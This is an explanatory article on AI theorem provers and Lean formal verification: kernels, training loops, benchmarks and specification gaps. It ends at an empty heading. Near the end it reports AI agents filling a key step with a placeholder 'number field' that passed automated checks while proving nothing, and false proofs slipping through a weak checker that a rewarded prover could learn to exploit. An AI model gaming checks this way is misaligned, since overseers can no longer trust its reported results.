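# AI specialised in mathematics and formal verification: how it works, what it could speed up, and what risks it carries

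## What a mathematics-specific AI system is and how computers check proofs

AI for mathematics is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to solve mathematical problems, prove theorems and check proofs. It is as old as AI itself. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) calls Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the first AI program in history. The results of 2026 are far more significant. On September 8, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, according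 to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Both results came with computer code that a machine can check step by step.

Mathematics is a formal domain, where fixed rules settle whether an answer is right. Much of computing is formal too. An AI that became very strong in such domains and stayed mediocre elsewhere might make software far more reliable and speed up work in physics and engineering that depends on a proof, before any machine could run a laboratory or a firm. It might also do damage. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* mentions that in July 2026 Claude found flaws in two cryptographic algorithms that expert reviewers had missed. Both attackers and defenders can use such flaws. The question is whether AI that is strong only in formal domains could bring large benefits before general AI does, and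 at what risk.

Adam Marblestone argues in the magazine Asterisk that there is reason to expect AI to advance faster in mathematics than in other fields, because a computer can check the work. A Go program can learn from a vast number of games because the rules determine who won. No such rules determine whether an essay or a business plan is good, and human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Mathematics can express far more than Go, yet a computer can still check whether a proof is correct. Marblestone sits on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, the most widely used proof-checking software in AI work, so he has a stake in the matter. His argument is about how fast mathematical skill can grow, and he leaves open how far that skill carries over to anything else.

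### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call a system "narrow" or "mathematics-specific" may be referring to what went into it, what may come out of it, or what it is good at. A system can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another.

One way to specialise an AI system in mathematics is through its training data. NuminaMath won the first AIMO Progress Prize, a contest for AI on high-school problems, in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 unpublished problems. According to Yang and colleagues, its builders started with a language model already trained on many mathematical web pages, then trained it on 860,000 problems with worked solutions. Its training data was therefore narrow, at least in the later stages (models of this type usually start as general or coding models). But NuminaMath writes free text and Python code, and nothing in its design prevents it from writing a letter or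 a recipe, though it might do so badly.

A system's outputs can be restricted to mathematics even when a general model is used to build it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes its proofs in Lean, and a checker accepts or rejects them. DeepMind had too little training material in Lean, so it used a version of Gemini, its general model, to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. In principle, a developer could go further and put a general model inside a provability oracle, a hypothetical system that outputs only whether it found a checked proof of a given statement.

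We learn what a model is good at by testing it. Suppose a model had read the whole web and was allowed to write anything, but proved theorems beyond any living mathematician and handled a contract dispute worse than a junior clerk. It would be narrow only in skill. A system's output can also be narrow while its work draws on broader skills. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic set Claude to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The product was confined to mathematics, but some of the work was not especially mathematical. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents also planned, divided tasks, reviewed each other's statements and revised their estimates of the time remaining.

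The difference matters because the question above is whether mathematical skills will arrive well before other skills. A developer chooses a system's training data and permitted outputs directly but can only influence the skills that result, and limiting the outputs does not change those skills.

### Formal proof, from axioms to kernel

A proof explains why a claim must hold in every case. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because each is twice some whole number, and 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Readers fill in many unstated steps, such as the rule that allows one to take out the 2. This does no harm in a short proof, but a long one can leave readers with more unstated steps than they can check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees of the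 *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, reports that this led Hales to look for a way to have a computer check the proof.

A formal proof includes every step, so the reader doesn't have to fill in any gaps. It starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and uses a fixed list of rules to derive new statements from old ones. The statement to prove is written as a formula in a precise language, and the proof records how the rules lead to that formula. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows the rules, regardless of what the symbols mean.

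People write such proofs in software called a proof assistant. Lean is one, and Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older examples. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization now develops it. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, so nobody has to start again from the axioms. In 2024 Yang and colleagues reported that Mathlib had 161,483 theorems. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* gives 285,000 theorems and about 135,000 definitions, many of which software generated automatically.

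Here is a complete Lean file that uses no library. It defines the counting numbers and proves that zero plus any number equals that number, a theorem that Yang and colleagues also use as their example.

```lean
inductive N where
  | zero : N
  | succ : N → N

def add : N → N → N
  | m, .zero   => m
  | m, .succ n => .succ (add m n)

theorem zero_plus (n : N) : add .zero n = n := by
  induction n with
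  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [add, ih]
```

The first block defines a data type called `N`. A value of type `N` is either `zero` or the successor (`succ`) of another value, so two is `succ (succ zero)`. The second block defines addition by two rules: m plus zero is m, and m plus the successor of n is the successor of m plus n. Neither rule covers a zero on the left, so the theorem needs a proof.

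The line that begins with `theorem` states the claim. The text after `by` is a list of tactics, which are commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones until none remain. `induction n` splits the goal into two. The first is the claim for zero, and the second is the claim for the successor of k, under the assumption, named `ih`, that it holds for k. For zero, the goal is 0 + 0 = 0. The first rule of addition reduces the left side to zero, and `rfl` closes any goal whose two sides compute to the same thing. For the successor, the goal is 0 + succ k = succ k. The tactic `rw` first uses the definition of `add` to rewrite the left side as succ (0 + k), then uses `ih` to replace the part in brackets with k. Both sides are now succ k, which finishes the proof.

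Now keep the proof and change the claim to a false one, that any number added to itself gives itself back:

```lean
theorem wrong (n : N) : add n n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [add, ih]
```

The case of zero still passes, since 0 + 0 is 0. In the other case, the definition of addition turns the goal into succ (succ k + k) = succ k. The assumption `ih` is about k + k, which doesn't appear in the goal, so the rewrite fails and Lean reports an error there. No other proof would work either, because the statement is false when the number is 1, as 1 + 1 is not 1.

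Here the tactic caught the mistake. If a faulty tactic had missed it, the kernel would still have rejected the proof. Every tactic has to produce a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's small core language, and the kernel only checks these terms. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. The same is true of an AI that proposes tactics. Even if the AI is unreliable or incomprehensible, whether its proofs can be trusted depends only on the kernel's check.

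Much therefore depends on the kernel being correct, so its designers keep it small. According to *What is the kernel?*, its main jobs are to work out the type of a term, compute with expressions, decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and check declarations of new types such as `N` above. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes two ways proof assistants isolate this core. Some make "theorem" a protected kind of data that only a few trusted functions can create. Lean and Coq instead write the proof out as a certificate that a separate program can read later, so nobody has to rely on a single checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean that can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Lean has had bugs, and a bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another that a different person wrote in a different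 language.

### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A checker reads a proof once, but someone looking for a proof has to choose among many plausible moves at every point. Suppose there are 20 candidate tactics at each point and the shortest proof takes 15 of them. The checker performs 15 steps, while a blind search has 20 to the power of 15, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, possible sequences to consider. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists, so a year of searching without success may mean that the proof is long or that there is none. Provers are AI systems designed to search for formal proofs by making good guesses about which moves to try.

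Checking a proof can still take a lot of computation, because formal proofs are long and a single step may contain a long calculation that the kernel must carry out. The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) includes a guess that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few theorems from that field exist in Lean.

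The Fermat project gives some idea of how much work it takes to find a proof and to check one. Dozens of Claude agents worked for eleven days on the formal proof and produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model generates), after earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Humans wrote only one line, the statement of the theorem. The Next Web estimates the cost at $300,000, using the list price of a comparable model, though nobody paid that amount. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a human effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, checked the proof by compiling its 13.4 million lines on a 96-core machine. This took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib, but Buzzard did not have to follow the argument to learn that it held. The comparison understates the gap between finding and checking,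 because Claude was translating a proof known since the 1990s rather than discovering one.

Nobody had a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to translate. Alpöge's code is about 17 million lines long, and the Lean organisation declared "full confidence" in it one day after his announcement. ASCII.jp, in *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, reports a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities from the same day, saying that several people had built the code, several checkers had accepted the proof, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves matches Mathlib's standard definition of the hypothesis. People will take much longer to understand the argument.

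### Proofs as programs

The kernel checks a proof by type checking, which most programmers use in some form every day. A type describes a kind of data, such as a number, text or a list of dates. If a programmer declares that a function returns a number, the type checker confirms that it cannot return text.

The Curry–Howard correspondence extends this idea to logic. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program that yields a value of that type. "A and B" is the type of pairs that consist of a proof of A and a proof of B. "If A then B" is the type of functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. The theorem `zero_plus` is a function too: apply it to three and it returns a proof that 0 + 3 = 3. Its induction is what programmers know as recursion, a function that calls itself on a smaller input. A one-line example shows both readings at once:

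```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

This program takes a pair `h` and returns its two parts in the opposite order. Read as a proof, it shows that "A and B" implies "B and A". Without the swap, a proof of A would appear where a proof of B is required, and Lean would report a type error.

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so one file can hold a program, a statement about what the program does and a proof of that statement. A prover built for theorems about numbers can therefore also attempt theorems about code without switching languages.

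Formal verification means proving that a program, chip or protocol meets a stated specification. For a small program the specification often consists of a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The following three lines compute a midpoint between two whole numbers, as many search routines do, with the division rounded down:

```
d   := hi - lo
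h   := d / 2
mid := lo + h
```

The precondition is lo ≤ hi, and the postcondition is lo ≤ mid ≤ hi. After the first line d is at least zero, by the precondition. After the second, h lies between zero and d. After the third, mid lies between lo and lo + d, which is hi. Without the precondition the claim fails: lo = 10 and hi = 4 give mid = 7, which is below lo. A tester can try a million pairs of numbers, whereas the proof covers every pair. In Lean the precondition becomes an assumption and the postcondition becomes the conclusion:

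```lean
theorem mid_ok (lo hi : Int) (pre : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ lo + (hi - lo) / 2 ∧ lo + (hi - lo) / 2 ≤ hi := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` automatically proves simple inequalities between whole numbers. The theorem proves only the stated postcondition, which a useless program that always set `mid` to `lo` would also meet. It also assumes that whole numbers can be any size, but a real computer limits how large they can be.

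Engineers already do this with code in commercial use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used existing tools to convert cryptographic programs from the language Rust into Lean. They drew the specifications from libraries of formal cryptography and left the remaining proofs to two specialised provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph. The kernel checked every proof, so a mistake by either prover could waste time but could not lead to a false proof being accepted. The kernel does not check the conversion from Rust to Lean, so if the conversion misrepresents the program, the kernel will accept a correct proof about the wrong code.

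## How AI systems learn to find formal proofs

A prover learns to choose good tactics mostly by practice, because people have written too few formal proofs for it to learn from. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Mathlib then provided only about 300,000 pairs of a proof state (the goals still open, with the assumptions available for each) and the tactic that a person applied there. Those pairs can teach a model to write valid Lean. To get much further, developers run a loop in which the model attempts proofs, the kernel checks them, and the proofs that pass become new training material.

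### The training loop

The loop starts with a stock of formal statements without proofs. Hand-written ones are scarce, so developers get most of them by autoformalization, which uses AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. The model tries to prove these statements, often many times each, and the kernel accepts or rejects every attempt. This provides a verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer calculates without human judgement. The reward is usually 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else.

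The training software then adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the proofs that the kernel accepted. It also shifts practice towards statements that the model proves only some of the time, or adds harder ones, because the model has little left to learn from statements it proves every time and no successes to learn from on those it never proves. The loop then starts again.

The simplest version, expert iteration, adds each round's accepted proofs to the training data for the next round's model. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used it in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* for the first training stage of an open prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round, the model retried problems that earlier rounds had not solved.

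### The update as a formula

Reinforcement learning is the general name for training a model on rewards for its own attempts. Here the aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

```
J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ]      x drawn from D,  y drawn from π_θ( · | x)
```

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the stock of statements, x is one statement from it, and y is one attempted proof. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when it receives x; the letter π is short for "policy". R(x, y) is the reward, 1 or 0, and E is the average over statements and attempts. J is therefore just the share of attempts that succeed. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change θ:

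```
∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]
```

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ increases a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction that makes the attempt y more likely. Failed attempts have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing, while each accepted proof makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's last stage uses a refinement called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same statement. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give its objective, which in the notation above is:

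```
L(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i min( ρ_i·A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i )  −  β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)          ρ_i = π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x)
```

G is the number of attempts at one statement, y_i is the i-th attempt, r_i is its reward, and Σ_i sums over all G attempts. The advantage A_i is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. π_old is the version of the model that wrote the attempts, and ρ_i measures how much more likely the updated model is to write the same attempt. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Together, clip and min limit how much one batch of attempts can change the model. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference version π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

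In each training step, Ren and colleagues took 256 statements and generated 32 attempts at each. If the kernel accepts 2 of the 32, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. Each accepted proof then has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure one of about −0.26, so rare successes have a large effect on training. But if the kernel rejects all 32, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Researchers call this problem sparse reward. For a statement that the model proves in 1% of attempts, all 32 fail with probability 0.99³², or about 72%.

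Kim and Yun reduce it by also using Lean's report of which tactics failed. In their method, a rejected proof still earns some credit for the tactics before the first error. The failing tactic and those after it get a worse score, because the later steps build on a broken one. Each tactic's score enters the update at that tactic's first token. This is a process-level reward, as opposed to a single verdict on the whole proof.

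Rewarding valid steps brought modest gains. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition and other school-level problems, the success rate of one prover with seven billion parameters rose from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks, it stayed at about 19%. One likely reason is that a reward for valid steps doesn't distinguish useful tactics from valid ones that lead nowhere. For example, *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) includes a proof that its prover found for a factorisation of x² + 49. All thirty of the proof's tactics are valid in Lean, but three of them are enough.

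### AlphaProof

Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof's stock of statements by collecting about one million problems in ordinary language and having a version of Gemini translate each one many times, which produced about 80 million formal statements. They first trained the translator on about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. They then had it translate problems with a known correct translation and used AlphaProof to try to prove that each new version was equivalent to the correct one. When AlphaProof found a proof, the new translation was added to the training examples.

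The finished translator got 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems right on the first attempt. A wrong translation does little harm here, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on, even if it is false. AlphaProof was assigned at random to prove or disprove each statement.

AlphaProof uses a network of three billion parameters. The network reads a proof state and produces a set of candidate tactics, along with an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need. Around it runs a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The root of the tree is the theorem, each branch is a tactic that Lean has carried out, and each node is the proof state that resulted. The search repeatedly walks down from the root to the edge of the tree, and at each state s it takes the tactic a with the highest score:

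```
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( N(s, a) + 1 )
```

Q(s, a) equals γ^(n−1), where n is the estimated number of tactics still needed and γ is a constant below 1, so it is high when few steps seem to remain. π(a | s) is the probability the network gives the tactic, and the constant τ sharpens or flattens these probabilities. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried a at s, the sum adds these counts over all tactics b, and c(s) is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits to s. A tactic can therefore score well because it seems close to completing a proof or because the search has rarely tried it.

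Some tactics split a goal into several, as `induction` did in the proof of `zero_plus`, and every part then needs a proof. AlphaProof's search focuses on the part that looks hardest. It rates the state only by its longest branch, which favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network trains only on successful searches, learning to predict the tactics in the proof and the number of steps that remained at each point. This makes AlphaProof closer to expert iteration than to the group comparison in the formula for L.

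When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof runs the whole training loop again for that problem alone. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help, and the promising ones are used to generate more. This produces hundreds of thousands of related statements. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem, and stops when it has proved the original.

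In July 2024 the team froze AlphaProof before the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. In ten-minute searches, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

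AlphaProof proved all three of these problems after practising on variants of each for two to three days, far longer than contestants have. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, while a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first AI result at silver-medal level.

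The computing cost was large. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), and the main training loop took about 80,000. Each new problem costs more on top, as Hubert and colleagues measured on 258 past olympiad problems and 189 from the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America:

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
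|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing computing time from two minutes to twelve hours, a factor of 360, adds 10 to 12 percentage points. Increasing it from twelve hours to 500 days, a further factor of 1,000, adds another 15 to 17 points.

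### Four ways to organise the search

Designs differ in how much a model writes before Lean checks it. AlphaProof's tree search runs Lean after every tactic, so the network always works from the true proof state and never builds on an invalid step. This design requires a lot of preparation. As Kripner and Straka point out, such a prover needs human proofs split into single steps, a close connection to Lean and its own search software before it can run.

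A language model can instead write the whole proof as one text, which Lean checks at the end. Any language model can attempt this without special preparation, but it has to predict how each tactic changes the proof state, and one wrong step makes the whole proof fail. Reasoning in words first helps. With 32 attempts per problem, it raised the score of the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F from 73.8% to 82.4%. It also increased the model's output from about 760 tokens per problem to about 6,800.

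Another option is to split the theorem into subgoals. Ren and colleagues used this to make training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Here is what such a sketch could look like for the claim that n(n + 1) is always even:

```lean
theorem even_prod (n : Nat) : (n * (n + 1)) % 2 = 0 := by
  have h1 : n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := sorry
  have h2 : n % 2 = 0 → (n * (n + 1)) % 2 = 0 := sorry
  have h3 : n % 2 = 1 → (n * (n + 1)) % 2 = 0 := sorry
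  exact h1.elim h2 h3
```

Each `have` line states an intermediate claim, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The three claims are that n is even or odd, and that the product is even in each case. The last line derives the theorem from them. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, wrote sketches like this one. A prover about a hundred times smaller then tried to replace each `sorry` with a proof, and could use the earlier claims as assumptions.

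The team looked for problems that the small prover could not solve whole but could solve as separate subgoals. The team then joined the subgoal proofs into complete proofs, attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and trained the large model on a few hundred of these examples before reinforcement learning. The subgoals also served as extra, easier statements for the training loop.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used groups of agents to turn whole research papers into Lean, a task too long for any single attempt. The method involves no training, and every agent ran on OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 with different instructions and permissions. One agent writes a Lean file with all the statements the argument needs and `sorry` as a placeholder for every proof. A reviewer compares the main statements with the paper. Each worker agent then takes one lemma whose prerequisites already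 have proofs, and the software stops it from changing anything else. If a worker finds that a lemma is false or badly stated, it reports the problem and a repair agent revises the plan.

Without these restrictions, one early mistake can ruin many hours of later work. The agents completed seven theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, which required proving 258 lemmas and theorems in all. At list prices, this cost about $1,070, or roughly $4 per proof.

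### Repeated attempts

Provers of every design try again when they fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p = 0.01, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. The probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with three hundred attempts it rises to about 95%.

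Some problems are harder than others, so p differs between them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 attempts, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. If every problem had had the same 61.9% chance, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Repeated attempts help with problems on which the model has a small but real chance of success. If 8,192 attempts have failed to solve a problem, its p is probably below 0.04%, and a better model or a better plan is likely to help more than further attempts.

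All this requires a way to identify the correct proofs. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct, and a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. The reviewer then passes about a hundred wrong proofs along with the correct one, and someone still has to find it. The rate of false acceptances must be far lower than the success rate p, and a sound kernel brings it close to zero.

Prose proofs have no such filter. Zhang and colleagues cite a DeepMind search for solutions to Erdős's problems, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidates were "meaningfully correct". If a problem has a numerical answer, developers can take the most common answer among many attempts, but this method fails when correct attempts are rare.

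Heavy search also finds the flaws in a weak checker. NanoProof produced 12 false proofs of miniF2F problems, and the interactive program that connected it to Lean accepted them because the program did not pass each step to the kernel. Lean itself rejects the example that Kripner and Straka print. A prover rewarded for such proofs would learn to write more of them. Kripner and Straka fixed the program and also check every finished proof separately in Lean, as DeepMind's team does.

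### What a small budget buys

NanoProof is a small, open version of AlphaProof's design, with one billion parameters. Its supervised training took 16 hours on four graphics processors, and its training loop took 45 hours on four accelerators of another make. It solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. On the same version of the benchmark, AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two TPU-minutes of search per problem. But Kripner and Straka roughly estimate that AlphaProof's training loop alone used about 17,000 times as much computing as the whole NanoProof project.

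NanoProof practised on about 97,000 statements that others had already translated, so its budget leaves out translation, which took DeepMind more computing than the training loop itself. It also cannot yet handle olympiad or Putnam problems. A university group can now build a working prover of this type from scratch, but difficult problems still seem to take a great deal of computing or a large model that somebody else has paid to train.

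### Specialised provers and general models

It is hard to tell from the usual scores whether specialised training still gives an advantage. miniF2F no longer separates the best provers, since AlphaProof and Seed-Prover, both specialised systems, each reached 99.6% in 2025. Harder tests do separate provers, with AlphaProof solving 56.1% of a set of Putnam problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only 5.3%, but both are specialised, so the gap doesn't show whether specialisation helps. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* against comparing published results across systems, because the formal language, the translation of the problems, the library and the computing budget all differ.

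In 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same material from their two papers to LeanMarathon, which uses a general model with Lean as a tool, and to Aristotle, a specialised commercial prover. LeanMarathon proved all four theorems in the comparison and Aristotle proved none. On the first paper, Aristotle ran for 40 hours and left gaps at the two deepest steps. On the second, it ran for 24 hours and produced a 24-line file with the theorem unproved.

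This is weak evidence about the models themselves. The sample is tiny, and LeanMarathon's makers ran the test. They also report that an earlier version of their system worked on the first paper for twelve days and proved none of its main theorems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier version's repair agent being unable to read the original paper and its workers being allowed to give up on a lemma because its proof looked too long. If such design choices can make the difference between complete failure and complete success, Aristotle might also do much better inside a good framework, which the test did not try.

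Many of the strongest systems combine specialised provers with general models. On the miniF2F benchmark, the specialised prover BFS-Prover-V2 scored 86.1% alone and 95.1% with Gemini as a planner. In AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system from 2026, agents draft proofs in Lean and call AlphaProof to prove the subgoals. Nexus settled 9 of 353 open problems by Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, according to Zhang and colleagues. AlphaProof relied on Gemini to translate problems, suggest candidate answers and generate problem variants. Claude, which wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is also a general model. A developer who wanted a prover without general abilities would have to give up help from general models or use it only during training.

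### Where the loop stalls

The training loop can only improve a model on statements it sometimes proves. Ren and colleagues trained on statements that were challenging but within the model's reach, because the others would have earned only zero rewards. Subgoals and variants can provide intermediate steps towards a hard theorem. This works if a person or a model can guess what those steps are, which may be most of the difficulty in a deep open problem.

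Useful practice problems can also run short. AlphaProof's 80 million statements came from only about one million original problems, and their quality varied by field. In the olympiad sample, the translator correctly translated 81% of the algebra problems and 33% of the combinatorics problems at the first attempt. AlphaProof's best results on past olympiad problems were also higher in algebra (73%) than in combinatorics (20%). Poor practice material may explain part of that gap, though combinatorics may also be harder for this kind of search. Mathematicians also keep inventing new concepts in their research, and there are no statements to practise on until a concept has been defined. Hubert and colleagues contrast this with competition problems, which use a fixed stock of concepts.

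Provers also depend on what the library contains. In 2024, Mathlib lacked so much of olympiad geometry that many problems were impractical even to state, so DeepMind used a separate system for them. If only a few lemmas are missing, agents can supply them. LeanMarathon built a chain of results in probability that one of its source papers had compressed into a single sentence. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that agents can write far more if someone pays for the computing.

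When Zhang and colleagues tried LeanMarathon on OpenAI's 2026 disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, it failed because the disproof uses advanced number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents defined a dummy object, called it a number field, and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean and the project's other automatic checks accepted the file, although it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run then stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy did not have.

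## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it leaves open

Lean was right to accept the file about the dummy number field. Its theorems did follow from its definitions, but the definitions were not the ones mathematicians use. A checked proof comes with this guarantee and no more:

```
If    the kernel accepts a proof of the statement S from the axioms A,
and   the kernel accepts only proofs that follow its rules,
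then  S follows from A.
```

To conclude that what we meant is true, we also have to accept the axioms and know that S expresses what we meant, neither of which the kernel can check.

How much we have to assume about the axioms depends on the statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check this for any single number, so if the conjecture were false, Lean could prove that by calculation from a counterexample. If Lean could also prove the conjecture, its axioms would contradict each other. So to trust a Lean proof of a claim like this, all we need to assume about the axioms is that they are consistent. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this argument to claims that a program never enters an unsafe state, which have the same logical form. Other claims, such as that a program eventually stops, need a stronger assumption,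 because consistent axioms can still prove false claims of this kind.

Carneiro showed in earlier work that Lean's theory is consistent if standard set theory, extended with some very large infinite sets, is consistent. Nobody can remove the need for such an assumption, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In practice, misstated theorems and software bugs cause far more trouble than Lean's standard axioms.

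### When the formal statement means something else

The specification gap is the difference between what the formal statement says and what people meant. One missing condition can turn a famous problem into a triviality. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. To express "infinitely many" in Lean, one can state that for every number n there is such a pair beyond n. Suppose the translator forgets "beyond n":

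```lean
theorem twin (n : Nat) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

This proof uses 3 and 5 for every n, and Lean accepts it. The theorem is true, but it does not establish the conjecture. The correct statement also requires `n < p`.

Other gaps come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so the library assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines errors in Lean test sets, lists several examples, such as 2/0 being 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 being 0. A mathematician takes "a − b = 0" to mean that a equals b, but for natural numbers in Lean it means only that a is no larger than b.

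In software, a standard example is a sorting program whose specification requires the output to be in order and forgets to require the same elements:

```lean
def badSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ok (xs : List Nat) : (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that each element of the output is at most as large as every later one. `badSort` satisfies it by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, which has no elements out of order. The specification also needs to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input, which Lean writes as `(badSort xs).Perm xs`. Requiring only that every input element appears in the output would not be enough, because a program could then turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Even the full specification allows a program that tries every possible order and takes centuries to finish.

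Real projects have gaps of this type too. Ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its theorems, shown in a presentation by the Lean organisation, is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem does not cover compressed files that somebody else made. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip that found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

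Assumptions about hardware can fail in the same way. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a proof about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The theorem assumes that the proof assistant Rocq and a formal model of the processor are correct. During the work, the team found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model.

People often notice a false statement because every attempt to prove it fails. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. Each time, the agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a human found a counterexample. People can't notice a statement that is too weak this way, because its proof succeeds.

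### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

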